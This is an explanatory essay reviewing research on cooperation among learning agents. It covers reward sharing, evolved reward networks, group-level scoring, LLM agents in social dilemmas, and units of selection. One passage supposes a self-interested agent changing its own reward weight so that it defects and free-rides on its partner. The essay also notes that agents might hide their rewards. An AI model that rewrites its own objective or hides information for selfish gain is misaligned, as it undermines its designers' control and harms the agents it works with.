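
When agents shared all their reward with their team, typically four cleaned the river and only two picked apples. When each agent kept a weight of 0.2 on its own reward, two cleaned and four picked, and the average reward was 33% higher. Free-riding returned when agents put a weight of 0.4 on their own reward and the rest on the team's. One agent that should have cleaned tried to pick apples while an agent from another team cleaned the river.

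The agents under full sharing had no motive to free-ride, and a better division of labour would have raised the reward of all six. Their difficulty was therefore in learning. Radke and colleagues suggest that credit assignment becomes harder as more agents share a reward, though they didn't test this separately. The formula for the number of trials fits this suggestion. With six agents, full sharing requires six times as many trials, but a weight of 0.2 on self reduces this to 1.8 times as many. That weight also doubles what an agent gets for picking an apple, from a sixth of its value to a third.

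Choosing the best of 21 combinations exaggerates the gain somewhat. But the next four best also beat full sharing by about 30% or more, and all of them put a weight of at least 0.6 on the team. The result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of one setting, though it comes from one game with six agents.

Radke and colleagues also had 25 agents in five teams play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 5. Cooperating with a teammate raises the team's average payoff by 0.8 but the population's average by only 0.16. If an agent splits its weight between its own payoff and its team's average, it gains by cooperating with teammates when the team's weight is above 0.56. If it splits its weight between its own payoff and the population's average, the population's weight must be above 0.86. This may be why agents with a weight of 0.2 on their own payoff cooperated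 more when most of the remaining weight was on the team.

Agents with all their weight on team reward had an incentive to defect against outsiders, because cooperating with one lowers the team's average reward by 0.2. Yet when partners were equally likely to come from any team, almost all of these agents learned to cooperate with outsiders as well as teammates. Radke and colleagues suspect that the steady reward from cooperating with teammates encouraged cooperation in general.

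### Populations of altruists

In the prisoner's dilemma, every agent had the same τ. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) let preferences vary between agents in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*. They trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five.

Each agent has a target for how reward should be divided between itself and the rest of the group, expressed as an angle. At 0° the agent gets everything, at 45° it gets as much as the others do on average, and at 90° the others get everything. The agent learns from its own reward minus a penalty that grows with the distance from its target. Unlike a mixture with weight τ, the penalty doesn't depend on how much the group earns in total, and an agent with a target of 45° loses as much for earning half the others' average as for earning twice that average.

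The agents played two games, Cleanup and HarvestPatch. In HarvestPatch, apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby, so eating the last apple in a patch destroys the patch permanently. In the table, an equality of 1 means all agents earned the same.

| Targets in the population | HarvestPatch: total reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
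| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Populations made up entirely of altruists earned a lot of reward, but a few agents collected most of it while the rest worked for the group, since not every agent can give everything away. McKee and colleagues describe this as a variant of the lazy agent problem. In this variant, the "lazy" agents neglect to pick apples for themselves but still do the work that benefits others.

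McKee and colleagues conclude that varied preferences help. The table supports this less clearly than it seems to, because they trained no population in which every agent had a target of 75°. The high reward in Cleanup might therefore come from the lower average target (75° instead of 90°) rather than from variety. At 45°, where they trained both uniform and varied populations, variety made little difference. Among the varied populations with high averages, a wider spread went with a slightly higher median reward in HarvestPatch, but the effect in Cleanup wasn't significant.

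### The smallest transfer that removes a dilemma

If sharing makes learning harder, a designer should make agents share no more reward than necessary. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) calculates the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while cooperation remains its best choice whatever the others do. If an agent keeps a share s and divides the rest equally among the n − 1 others, this is equivalent to a mixture with τ = n(1 − s)/(n − 1).

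In the prisoner's dilemma where defecting gains a player 1 and cooperating gives the partner 3, each player can keep up to 75% of its reward (τ = 0.5). In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each can keep only 60% (τ = 0.8).

Willis and colleagues extended their game to more players in two ways. In the first version, the other players split a cooperator's 3 points equally. In the ring version, the next player in a circle gets all 3. If every player must share its reward equally with all the others, the two versions require the same amount of sharing. But in the ring, each player only needs to share with the one neighbour whose cooperation benefits it.

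| Players | Share kept when paying everyone equally | Equivalent τ | Share kept in the ring when paying one neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 0.50 | 75% |
| 3 | 60% | 0.60 | 75% |
| 10 | 25% | 0.83 | 75% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.98 | 75% |

A single τ for a large group may therefore impose far more sharing than the dilemma requires. But targeted payments don't help when everyone affects everyone else equally, and they are harder to calculate. The general method checks each player's choice against every combination of the others' choices, which takes 5,120 comparisons for ten players and more than ten million for twenty.

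Equal sharing also can't assign roles to agents. Willis and colleagues describe a game in which three players earn the most in total if exactly two cooperate. With enough equal sharing, all three ways of choosing the two cooperators are equilibria, but the players have no basis for choosing among them. Unequal sharing solves this by making defection best for one chosen player and cooperation best for the other two. The chosen defector gives most of its reward to the cooperators and ends up with 1.1, while they get about 3 each. Cleanup poses a similar problem, since the group does best when some agents clean and others pick.

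### Who sets the weight, and would an agent keep it?

In most of these systems, the designer sets the weight. Berner and colleagues changed team spirit by hand and called Rerun's schedule "far from optimized". They also tried choosing team spirit at random from four values for each game, but soon stopped because it didn't seem to help.

Radke and colleagues suggest adjusting the weights during training, either centrally or by letting each agent adjust its own. A central controller could set the weights to serve a goal for the whole population but might need a lot of computation, while letting agents adjust their own would make the system harder to analyse. Willis and colleagues discuss an algorithm called D3C, in which agents learn how much to share along with how to act. D3C is also designed to keep transfers small, so it can fall short of the best result for the group.

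A self-interested agent that could change its own weight τ would have a reason to lower it. Suppose two agents in the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 both have τ = 0.9. They cooperate and earn 3 each. If one resets its τ to 0, it learns to defect and earns 5. Its partner still maximizes its own mixed reward by cooperating, and earns 0. If both reset τ to 0, they earn 1 each. Choosing τ is therefore a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the original game. This matters little when one designer controls every agent, but Radke and colleagues point out that agents from different manufacturers may not be willing to share fully.

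Willis and colleagues propose binding contracts under which agents transfer part of their rewards to one another. If a contract takes effect only when both players sign, signing raises each player's earnings from 1 to 3, and neither can later withdraw its share. Courts could enforce such contracts, as could programs that make the payments automatically.

Even then, an agent might refuse to sign if it expects others to cooperate anyway. In the game of chicken that Willis and colleagues use, a player earns 4 by defecting against a cooperator but only 3 from mutual cooperation. A player confident that its partner will cooperate has no reason to give up reward to secure that cooperation.

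Selection can undermine sharing, just as self-interest can. If an outer loop copies agents according to their individual payoffs, and the copies inherit τ, agents that share less leave more copies, so each generation starts out sharing less than the one before.

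## Do learning agents cooperate when evolution scores the group?

If selection by individual payoffs undermines sharing, a designer can instead select by the group's result. Wang and colleagues did this to evolve part of the reward that agents learn from.

### Two games with delayed costs

Both games put five players on a grid for 1,000 steps. A player sees only a 15 × 15 square around itself and gets one point for each apple it picks.

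- In Cleanup, which Radke and colleagues also used, the river starts out too dirty for any apples to grow. They grow faster as players clean it, but cleaning earns nothing.
- In Harvest, as in HarvestPatch, apples grow back only if others remain nearby, and they grow faster if there are more of them. A player gains immediately by picking quickly, while the loss comes later and affects everyone.

Players can also tag one another. A tag takes 1 point from the tagger and 50 from its target, so it can punish a free-rider, but it lowers the group's total by 51.

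### Turning other players' apples into reward

As well as a policy network, each agent has a reward network, which adds an internal reward u to the points it earns in the game. The reward network takes five numbers as input, one for each player's rewards, with the agent's own number always first. It has two hidden nodes:

u = v₁ × max(0, w₁·f + b₁) + v₂ × max(0, w₂·f + b₂)

Here f is the list of five numbers, w₁ and w₂ are lists of five weights, and w₁·f is the sum of each number in f times its weight. Evolution adjusts only these ten weights, the constants b₁ and b₂, and the output weights v₁ and v₂, which makes 14 numbers in all. If u rises when other players pick apples, the agent can learn to clean the river even though cleaning earns it no points.

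In the backward-looking version, a player's number is a fading total of its recent rewards. At every step, the system multiplies the old total by 0.975 and adds the new reward, so an apple counts half as much after about 27 steps. Without this running total, the network would mostly compare players by who happened to pick an apple at that moment. In the forward-looking version, the number is the player's own estimate of its future rewards.

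The system trains a population of 50 policies as follows.

1. Play. It draws five policies for each game and runs 500 games in parallel.
2. Learn. Each policy learns from its points plus its internal reward.
3. Score. Fitness is a running average of points, without the internal reward. Each new game has a weight of 0.1%, so the average reflects roughly the last thousand games.
4. Copy. After an initial period of four million steps, the system starts replacing low scorers with altered copies of high scorers, as in other population-based training.

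Leaving u out of the fitness score matters, because otherwise a reward network could score highly just by producing large internal rewards.

### What the groups earned

Every experiment selected policies by the points their own player earned. The experiments differed in how the reward networks evolved and which agents played together. Where an experiment used a reward network, the table gives results for the backward-looking version.

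| Reward network | Players in a game | Score that selected the reward network | Group's total in Cleanup | Group's total in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | – | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Cooperators together | – | About 0 | About 400 |
| One per agent | Random | Own player's points | About 0 | Moderately above 400 |
| One per agent | Cooperators together | Own player's points | Very high | Very high |
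| One shared by all five | Random | Group's points | Very high | Very high |

A total of 400 in Harvest is what a group earns if everyone picks as fast as possible.

Individual reward networks didn't help in Cleanup when players met at random. An agent whose network makes it clean gets fewer apples, while its four random partners benefit. The network is therefore a strong altruist in a random trait group, and selection by the agent's own points works against it.

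The system ranked agents by how cooperative they were and matched those with similar ranks, so that cooperators played together. In Cleanup, the rank depended on how many steps an agent had spent cleaning in its last game. In Harvest, agents ranked as more cooperative the further they scored below the group's average. This is a crude measure, because an agent that is bad at harvesting also scores below average. Matching by rank has the same effect as high relatedness, because cooperators mostly help other cooperators.

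But matching did not help without a reward network, probably because an agent that learns only from its own points learns to stop cleaning, whoever its partners are, unless it inherits something that changes what it learns.

Shared networks did as well as individual networks with matching, and as well as a reward based on aversion to inequality that Hughes, Leibo and colleagues had designed by hand in 2018. Shared networks also don't need any measure of who cooperates. The forward-looking version did better than no network, but worse and less steadily than the backward-looking one, probably because the agents had to learn good forecasts before the network could use them. In Harvest, the forward-looking version also led to more tagging and a less equal division of points.

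The error bands in the published curves show how much the agents within a population differed. Because those agents copied one another and played together, the bands are a poor guide to how much the result would vary if the whole experiment were repeated.

### Sharing the network or scoring the group?

Wang and colleagues introduced two changes together: players shared a reward function, and evolution selected that function by the group's return. They conclude that this combination was enough to produce cooperation. That fairly describes the result, but it doesn't show how much each change contributed. Two more experimental conditions with random matching would separate their effects.

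| | Network scored by one player's points | Network scored by the group's points |
|---|---|---|
| One network per agent | Tested: no cooperation in Cleanup | Missing |
| One network shared by all five | Missing | Tested: cooperation |

The missing arm, in which the five players share a network, could score each game by the points of one player picked at random afterward. That player earns a fifth of the group's total on average, so the network that is best for the group would also have the highest expected score. Sharing a network might then be enough for cooperation without group scoring, just as the level of selection made no significant difference to teams of cloned robots. Scoring all five players would still make the score less noisy.

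In the other missing arm, each player would have its own reward network, and all five networks would receive the group's score. The calculation for random teams in the public goods game suggests this should favour cooperation too. A network that made one player contribute would raise its group's score, though the other four players would add noise. Averaging over about a thousand games would remove much of that noise.

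If both predictions are right, either change alone would have been enough. But the predictions come from games in which agents either contribute or don't, whereas these agents keep learning and their policies are still selected for their own points. Only running the missing arms of the experiment could show whether either change is enough by itself.

A third difference was that individual reward networks evolved along with their agents' policies, while shared networks evolved in a separate population and were paired with many different policies. An experiment could isolate the effect of this separation by evolving individual reward networks in their own population but still scoring each by its own player's points.

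Another useful comparison would be with agents that learn from the group's average reward. Radke and colleagues got good results in Cleanup with fixed mixtures of individual and shared rewards. The experiment therefore shows that evolution can find a reward that supports cooperation, but not that evolving the reward works better than choosing it by hand.

All the reward networks also had exact information about every player's rewards. The forward-looking version also needed the other agents' internal forecasts. Wang and colleagues made this assumption to study evolution separately from the quality of the signals, and suggested adding noise or deception later. Agents from different owners would have to infer one another's rewards from behaviour, and some might gain by hiding them.

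### What the evolved networks rewarded

The backward-looking shared networks evolved differently in the two games. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights ended up close to zero, so only one hidden node mattered. Wang and colleagues infer that it was enough for agents to find other players' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both output weights were large but had opposite signs.

Suppose all the weights on players' rewards are 1, and let s be the sum of the five fading totals. If v₁ and v₂ have opposite signs, the internal reward can rise and then fall as s grows. For example, if v₁ = 1, b₁ = 0, v₂ = −2 and b₂ = −20, the internal reward equals s until s reaches 20. Above 20 it is 40 − s, so further picking lowers it. These numbers are invented, but a reward of this shape would suit Harvest, where a group needs to pick apples without picking them too fast. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar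 explanation, though they infer it from the weights and didn't test it by changing them.

The weights on individual players' rewards were positive but otherwise arbitrary. Wang and colleagues attribute this to random matching, since there is no reason to treat the player in the third position differently from the one in the fourth. Random matching explains the weights on the other four players' rewards, but not the weight on the agent's own rewards, which are always in the first position.

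### Scoring a group by its weakest member

The group's total is only one possible group score. *Incentivising cooperation by rewarding the weakest member* (Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze, 2022) compared scoring groups by the mean, the minimum and the maximum of what their members collect. Four agents had 100 steps to gather food in a room of 16 × 16 tiles, and they could beep to one another and hand over food.

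The choice of score changes whether handing over food pays. Suppose the four agents collect 50, 40, 30 and 20 pieces.

| What happens to the food | Final amounts | Mean | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives any away | 50, 40, 30, 20 | 35 | 20 | 50 |
| The richest gives 10 to the poorest | 40, 40, 30, 30 | 35 | 30 | 40 |
| The poorest gives everything to the richest | 70, 40, 30, 0 | 35 | 0 | 70 |

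The mean depends only on the total, the minimum favours equal amounts, and the maximum favours giving everything to one agent. One drawback of the minimum as a signal is that it doesn't change when an agent other than the weakest collects more food.

Schossau and colleagues evolved agents for 50,000 generations, with 40 runs of each condition. Groups consisted of either four clones or four random members of the population. Clone groups scored by the mean or the minimum collected the most food, with no significant difference between the two scores. Clones scored by the minimum also divided the food almost equally, whereas under the maximum one agent ended up with most of it.

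They also trained Q-learning agents on a smaller grid, using the same three scores as rewards. A single learner controlling all four agents did better than four separate learners under every score, and the minimum again gave the most equal division. This part of the study did not copy agents, so it is evidence about shared reward rather than selection.

The journal version, *Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member* (2025), reports that the minimum also led to more equal results when agents had to cross an intersection. The same three researchers wrote both papers, so this isn't an independent replication. According to its abstract, the agents did better than purely selfish ones, but none of the foraging conditions scores agents by their own food. Gathering food in this room also required no explicit cooperation, and selection by individual scores worked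 well in the similar task that Waibel and colleagues gave their robots. The study is therefore good evidence about how a group score affects the division of food, but not about whether group scoring prevents free-riding.

### Selecting how agents learn

Selection can also change how an agent learns without changing what it values. The Q-learning agents in Mintz and Fu's public goods games choose actions partly at random, and a temperature T controls how randomly. If free-riding earns d more than contributing, an agent with accurate estimates contributes with probability 1/(1 + exp(d/T)). For d = 0.1, this probability is 12% at a temperature of 0.05 and 45% at 0.5. Selection for a higher temperature can therefore increase contributions even if no agent cares about the others.

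Mintz and Fu analysed how temperature evolves when selection depends on each agent's own payoff. In three-player games, temperature rose, fell or settled at an intermediate value, depending on how the reward grew with the number of contributors. They didn't study scoring agents by the group's payoff, so their results don't show whether that would favour a different temperature.

### Language models that inherit strategies

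Language models can pass on strategies as text. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), 12 copies of a model play a donor game. Each starts with 10 units and writes down a strategy. In every round, half the agents are donors and choose how much to give to a random partner, who receives twice that amount. The roles then switch, and no two agents meet twice.

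If everyone always gives everything away, half the agents finish the 12 rounds with 61,440 units and the other half with nothing. The average is 30,720, compared with 10 if nobody gives. To prevent the last round from deciding who survives, Vallinder and Hughes run the game twice in each generation, reversing the roles the second time. The six agents with the most resources survive, and six new ones write strategies after reading the survivors' strategies and scores.

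Selection here acts on individuals, and a donation directly lowers the donor's chance of surviving. A donor can see what its partner gave in the previous round and what earlier donors in the chain gave, up to three rounds back. Cooperation can therefore spread through reputation if agents give more to generous partners.

Over ten generations, average resources rose in populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell slightly in populations of GPT-4o, and did not reliably rise in populations of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Even the Claude populations cooperated in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation donated on average 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation fails when initial donations are below some threshold, though five runs are too few to locate it.

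When agents could see only one round back instead of three, cooperation increased less in the Claude populations, which supports the idea that reputation explains the increase. A second variant let donors punish a partner by spending x units to take away 2x. This seemed to help Claude, which punished in only 0.06% of encounters, while Gemini punished in 14% and ended up much poorer.

It is less clear that selection caused the increase. A language model rewrites a strategy rather than copying it with random errors, and its training may make the new version more or less generous. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less so. Donations could therefore change in the observed directions even if the survivors were chosen at random. For this reason, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) adds a neutral condition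 without selection to its own experiment.

Selection between groups could also act on the differences between runs. An experimenter could run several populations side by side, replace populations that have low average resources with copies of those that have high averages, and compare the result with a control in which populations are copied at random. Vallinder and Hughes kept every population separate, so a cooperative one never replaced an uncooperative one.

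### Teams that compete but leave no copies

Groups can compete without selection between them. They compete when one group succeeds at another's expense or when they try to outscore each other. Selection between groups also requires the result to affect how many copies the groups or their members leave.

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, studied competition without selection. Six copies of a model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas under three conditions:

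- repeated interaction: everyone plays everyone else and aims for the highest personal score;
- group competition: two teams of three play only against each other, and each agent aims for the highest team score;
- both: everyone plays everyone else, and agents aim for high personal and team scores.

The table shows how often the agents cooperated.

| Model | Repeated interaction | Group competition | Both |
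|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Tonini and Galke conclude that competition between teams can increase cooperation when agents also interact repeatedly. Qwen3 and Phi-4 fit this pattern, but Cogito doesn't. Cogito did worst on questions about the game, so it may not have understood the teams' incentives.

The instructions might explain much of the increase even if rivalry had no effect. In the third condition, 6 of the 15 matches are between teammates. Two teammates together earn 6 points in a round if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. An agent that cared only about its team's total would cooperate with teammates and defect against outsiders, so it would cooperate 40% of the time if all matches were equally long. In the group competition condition, agents never play a teammate, so they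 can't help one by cooperating.

Most of the extra cooperation by Qwen3 and Phi-4 occurred between teammates. Testing whether rivalry matters would require teams that aim for a high total score but have no opposing team to beat. Both models also cooperated more in the first round of a match, even though the prompt hid the partner's identity. The match could continue after that round, so an agent still had a reason to make a good first impression.

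None of these agents had successors. The team's score appeared only in the instructions, where it worked more like a shared reward than group fitness.

### Copying the most successful users

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing selection between groups. They simulated 512 users, who each choose one of three language models and a Collective or Selfish attitude. The model writes a strategy to match the attitude, then turns it into a program. The programs play in random groups of 4 or 64 for 20 rounds.

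After four games, each user compares its total payoff with that of another user chosen at random, and may copy that user's model and attitude. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the chance of copying is 50% if the two payoffs are equal and 73% if the other user's is higher by 1, the largest possible difference. Selection is therefore fairly weak, but it continues for 2,000 generations.

Willis and colleagues used a public goods game, a collective-risk game in which everyone gains if at least half the group contributes, and a game in which players harvest a common resource. In the table, welfare is 0% at the worst possible total payoff and 100% at the best.

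| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

In the public goods and common resource games, small groups had a larger number of Collective users, which the paper calls "likely due to group selection". The makeup of small groups varies more by chance. If half the users are Collective, a random group of four has a one in 16 chance of containing only Collective users, but for a group of 64 the chance is about one in 18 billion billion. When groups are small, Collective users in all-Collective groups can therefore do well enough to make up for the losses of those in mixed groups.

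But group size also changes what an individual gains by cooperating. In the public goods game, the pool doubles, so a contributor gets back half of each unit in a group of four but only 3% in a group of 64. In the common resource game, a player can double its immediate harvest by taking more than its share. If it does this every round while the others show restraint, it earns only about 15% more over 20 rounds in a group of four, because the shrinking stock reduces its own later harvests, but about 97% more in a group of 64.

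Small groups may therefore cooperate more just because a free-rider gains less in them. Conditional strategies may also work better there, since in a group of four one defector is a third of another player's partners. One could test the first explanation in the public goods game by multiplying the pool by 32 in groups of 64, which would keep the return on a contribution at a half. If small groups still had more Collective users, the difference in returns couldn't be the explanation.

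Willis and colleagues also found that changing the number of games made little difference to their results, which gives the group selection explanation less support than one might expect. They had reasoned that playing few games preserves the luck of being in a good group, which they consider the signal for multilevel selection, while playing many games averages it out. In random groups, the direction of selection depends on each type's average payoff, so a user's luck in a few games mainly adds noise.

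Cooperation did better in earlier work on two-player games. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in a previous study, cooperative strategies written by language models usually dominated under selection in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player with one partner can respond directly to that partner's defection, but withholding a contribution in a group of 64 also punishes everyone who cooperated.

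*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) gives a clearer example of individual selection harming a group. It uses a collective-risk game in which a group of language-model agents, called a table, has to reach a target together. When the whole population sits at one table, selection favours Qwen3-235B, which contributes less than the other players. At a risk level of 0.9, groups reached the target in 47% of games when the models were chosen by selection, compared with 76% when they were chosen by chance.

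In populations of at least seven or eight agents, selection instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. An agent at a single table can gain an advantage by doing better than its neighbours even if everyone does badly, but this advantage matters less in a larger population. The winning model also changed under weak selection. It changed again when the researchers removed one of the candidates, so the result depends on which models are competing.

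Individual selection can also favour cooperation, without any group score, if the rules ensure that cooperating benefits the individual agent. *CoopEval* (2026) tested language models in social dilemmas with mechanisms such as contracts. When better-performing models became more common, 90% to 100% of outcomes were cooperative. Willis and colleagues had proposed binding contracts for the same purpose in 2023.

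These studies vary group size, population size or the rules of the game. A direct test of the level of selection would keep all three fixed and compare copying the same language-model agents according to their own payoffs with copying them according to their group's.

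## Which parts of a learning system are the units of selection?

A designer can score a group without copying it, as Waibel and colleagues did with their heterogeneous robot teams. Biologists and philosophers call the things that selection acts on "units of selection". They disagree about what qualifies, but their criteria help identify what an algorithm with several nested parts is selecting.

### Copying, interacting and reproducing

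Lewontin's three conditions (variation, differences in fitness, and inheritance) can apply to anything from molecules to ecosystems. Inheritance requires a correlation in fitness between parents and offspring, which accurate copying doesn't guarantee. Lewontin's example is a gene with two forms, where individuals with one copy of each do best. Selection then holds the two forms at stable frequencies, at which fitter parents no longer have fitter offspring.

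In 1980, the philosopher David Hull separated two roles that Dawkins had combined in the replicator. Hull's replicator passes on its structure directly when it is copied, while his interactor deals with its environment "as a cohesive whole", in a way that makes some replicators leave more copies than others (*Units and Levels of Selection*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005). A fast deer is an interactor, and the genes that make it fast are replicators. In *Individuality and adaptation across levels of selection*, Gould and Lloyd (1999) argue that interactors are the units that matter causally, and that they exist at several levels.

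An interactor need not have adaptations. The encyclopedia's example is the peppered moth. Dark moths became more common because they suited a changed environment, but they had always been within the population's range of variation. Some biologists reserve the word "adaptation" for traits that selection has built up beyond that range, such as the specialised beaks of Darwin's finches. By this standard, a type of team that spreads because its members happened to suit each other isn't yet an adaptation. For it to become one, its members would have to change over generations to fit one another better.

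In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) asks what it takes for a collective to reproduce. He starts from the idea that reproduction makes a new individual, caused mainly by particular earlier individuals of the same kind. If we said that only the buffalo reproduce when a herd grows and splits, the same reasoning would reduce human reproduction to the reproduction of cells.

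Godfrey-Smith treats reproduction as a matter of degree. A collective is a clearer case of a reproducer when it starts from a narrow bottleneck such as a single cell, when only some of its parts specialise in reproduction, and when its parts depend heavily on one another. Humans meet all three criteria much better than buffalo herds, which meet them poorly.

Okasha's account of multilevel selection 2 also sets a stricter standard than Hull's, because a type of group can become more common through this kind of selection only if its daughter groups resemble it.

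### Six candidates

The table applies these criteria to parts of a learning system. The entries describe common arrangements, and a designer can change any of them.

| Candidate | What varies | What the algorithm copies | Whose score decides | Do a team's qualities pass to its successors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter settings | Learning rates and similar numbers | The settings, usually along with the agent's weights | The agent's | No |
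| Saved checkpoint of a policy | The weights, including what the agent has learned | The weights | The agent's | Only the skills that this agent brings to a new team |
| Policy with its reward function | Behaviour, and what the agent learns from | Both together | The agent's, which may be an estimate based on team results | Only what this agent brings, including how it will go on learning |
| Team with fixed members | The combination of members | All the members together | The team's | Yes, except for changes from mutation and learning |
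| Team drawn at random for one match | The combination of members | Single members | The members', estimated from team results | Separate skills in part, but not the combination |
| Whole training population | Nothing, if there is only one | Nothing, unless the designer runs several | The population's, if there are several to compare | Yes, if the algorithm copies it whole |

When the algorithm loads a saved checkpoint in place of a weaker agent, the population contains a new individual with an identifiable parent. Saving the checkpoint isn't reproduction in itself. If an engineer reloads it after a crash, the same agent resumes training, which is closer to what Godfrey-Smith calls growth.

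Hyperparameters are harder to classify because they are rarely copied alone. Geneticists have a similar problem with genes that tend to be inherited together, and have long debated how large a piece of the genome to treat as one replicator. In population-based training, a poor learning rate can spread because the algorithm copies it along with good weights, so the spread of a setting is weak evidence that the setting is good.

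### Capture the flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents to play a video game in teams of two (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). A team scores by carrying the other team's flag back to its own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. The researchers announced in *Capture the Flag* (2019) that *Science* had published the work.

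Training goes as follows.

1. Draw players. The system picks one agent at random and then three different ones, favouring agents of similar skill. It assigns the four to two teams at random and repeats the draw for every match.
2. Learn. Each agent learns from an internal reward, which gives its own value to each of 13 events. The events include captures by the agent, its teammate and its opponents.
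3. Rate. The system converts match results into an Elo rating for each agent, a measure of skill borrowed from chess. It assumes that a team's strength is the sum of its members' ratings.
4. Compare. For each agent, the system periodically samples another and estimates the result of a match between two copies of one and two copies of the other.
5. Copy. If the gap is large enough, the weaker agent takes over the stronger one's policy, internal reward and hyperparameters. The system occasionally changes an inherited value by 20%, and lets the agent learn for 1,000 games before changing it again.

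The paper gives a copying threshold of 70%, which probably means the better pair would win at least 70% of the time. This corresponds to a gap of about 74 rating points between the two agents. If the two agents had equally good teammates, the better agent's team would win only about 60% of the time.

The system compares pairs of copies of the same agent, which never play together in training because the four players in a match are always different agents. The algorithm uses team results to estimate the quality of individual agents. Thirty agents can form 435 pairs, but the ratings describe all of them with 30 numbers. If two agents play unusually well together, the ratings can't record this as a property of the pair.

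During a match, a team fits Hull's description of an interactor quite well. It wins or loses as a whole, and the result affects which agents leave copies. But nothing copies the team, so it resembles a trait group that dissolves after five minutes. Godfrey-Smith describes a similar case, in which a goby and a shrimp share a hole in the sand but reproduce separately. He thinks it is a stretch to say that the pair reproduces.

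The agent, including its internal reward as well as its policy, is a much better candidate for what evolves here. Jaderberg and colleagues tested how much evolving the reward helped by having two copies of an agent collect flags together in a cooperative game without opponents. None of the agents had trained on this game. Agents trained with their training game's standard point values averaged 14 flags per match, while otherwise similar agents with evolved rewards averaged 23. The comparison supports evolving the reward, but it doesn't show whether a reward should stay with the policy that used it.

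Training with constantly changing teammates favours agents that play well with many partners. In tournaments with randomly drawn teams, the trained agents had a higher win rate than strong human players, both as teammates and as opponents. This ability belongs to the individual agent, which keeps it when it joins a new team.

### Copying the whole roster

Suppose instead that the algorithm copies both members of a winning team and keeps the copies together. To see the difference, imagine a large population in which half the agents only attack and half only defend. A team with one of each beats a team of two attackers or two defenders 80% of the time, and all other matches are even.

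If teams form at random, half of them are mixed. A mixed team faces another mixed team half the time and wins 65% of its matches overall, while a uniform team wins 35%. But attackers and defenders are equally likely to be in a mixed team, so both types win 50% on average. An algorithm that copies single agents therefore favors neither type.

The table shows the share of mixed teams if the algorithm makes copies in proportion to wins.

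| | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy single agents and redraw the teams | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Copy whole rosters | 50% | 65% | 79% | 89% |

Both schemes use the same matches and team scores. Teams vary and differ in success under both, but only the second scheme meets Lewontin's third condition at the level of the team. For teams to evolve as units, the successors of a good team have to inherit what made it good, and a team score alone doesn't ensure that.

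Copying single agents does keep both types in the population. If 80% of the agents were attackers, defenders would be paired with the other type more often than attackers would. Defenders would win 64% of their matches and attackers 46%, so defenders would become more common. But random pairing can never make more than half the teams mixed. The same is true of Lewontin's gene with two forms, where mating keeps breaking up the best combination. Apple growers avoid this problem by cloning. According to Godfrey-Smith, every Red Delicious tree derives from a single tree in Iowa.

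The contrast is less sharp when members' skills add up. Suppose skills vary independently, and the algorithm puts a copy of one member of a team with random partners. The correlation between the old team's strength and the new team's is then 1/n for teams of n, which is a half for pairs and a fifth for teams of five, so some of a good team's quality passes to the new team. When success depends entirely on the combination, as with the attackers and defenders, the correlation is zero.

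Roster copying already exists, for example in the method for evolving complete teams from *Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Miconi's algorithm is a less clear case because it recombined the populations it selected, so a successor could lose a combination that had worked well in one parent.

By Godfrey-Smith's criteria, a copied roster is still closer to a buffalo herd than to an animal. It has no bottleneck, since every member is copied separately, and no member specialises in reproduction. Waibel and colleagues' teams of clones resemble an animal more in one respect, because each team grows from a single genome. A mutation in that genome reaches all ten robots, so the team has no internal genetic differences for selection to act on.

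### Reward networks that change partners

The shared reward networks that Wang and colleagues evolved fit neither scheme, because they evolve in a separate population from the policies and are paired with different policies in each game. Wang and colleagues call the policies lower-level units and the reward networks higher-level units. They acknowledge that this isn't the prototypical case of multilevel selection, because the lower-level units do not stay with the same higher-level unit.

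A higher-level unit usually contains the lower-level ones, as a herd contains buffalo. A reward network is instead a small component that all five players use, and it contains no policies. It counts as higher-level because the group's result determines whether it survives. The reward network is the replicator, and the five players together are the interactor.

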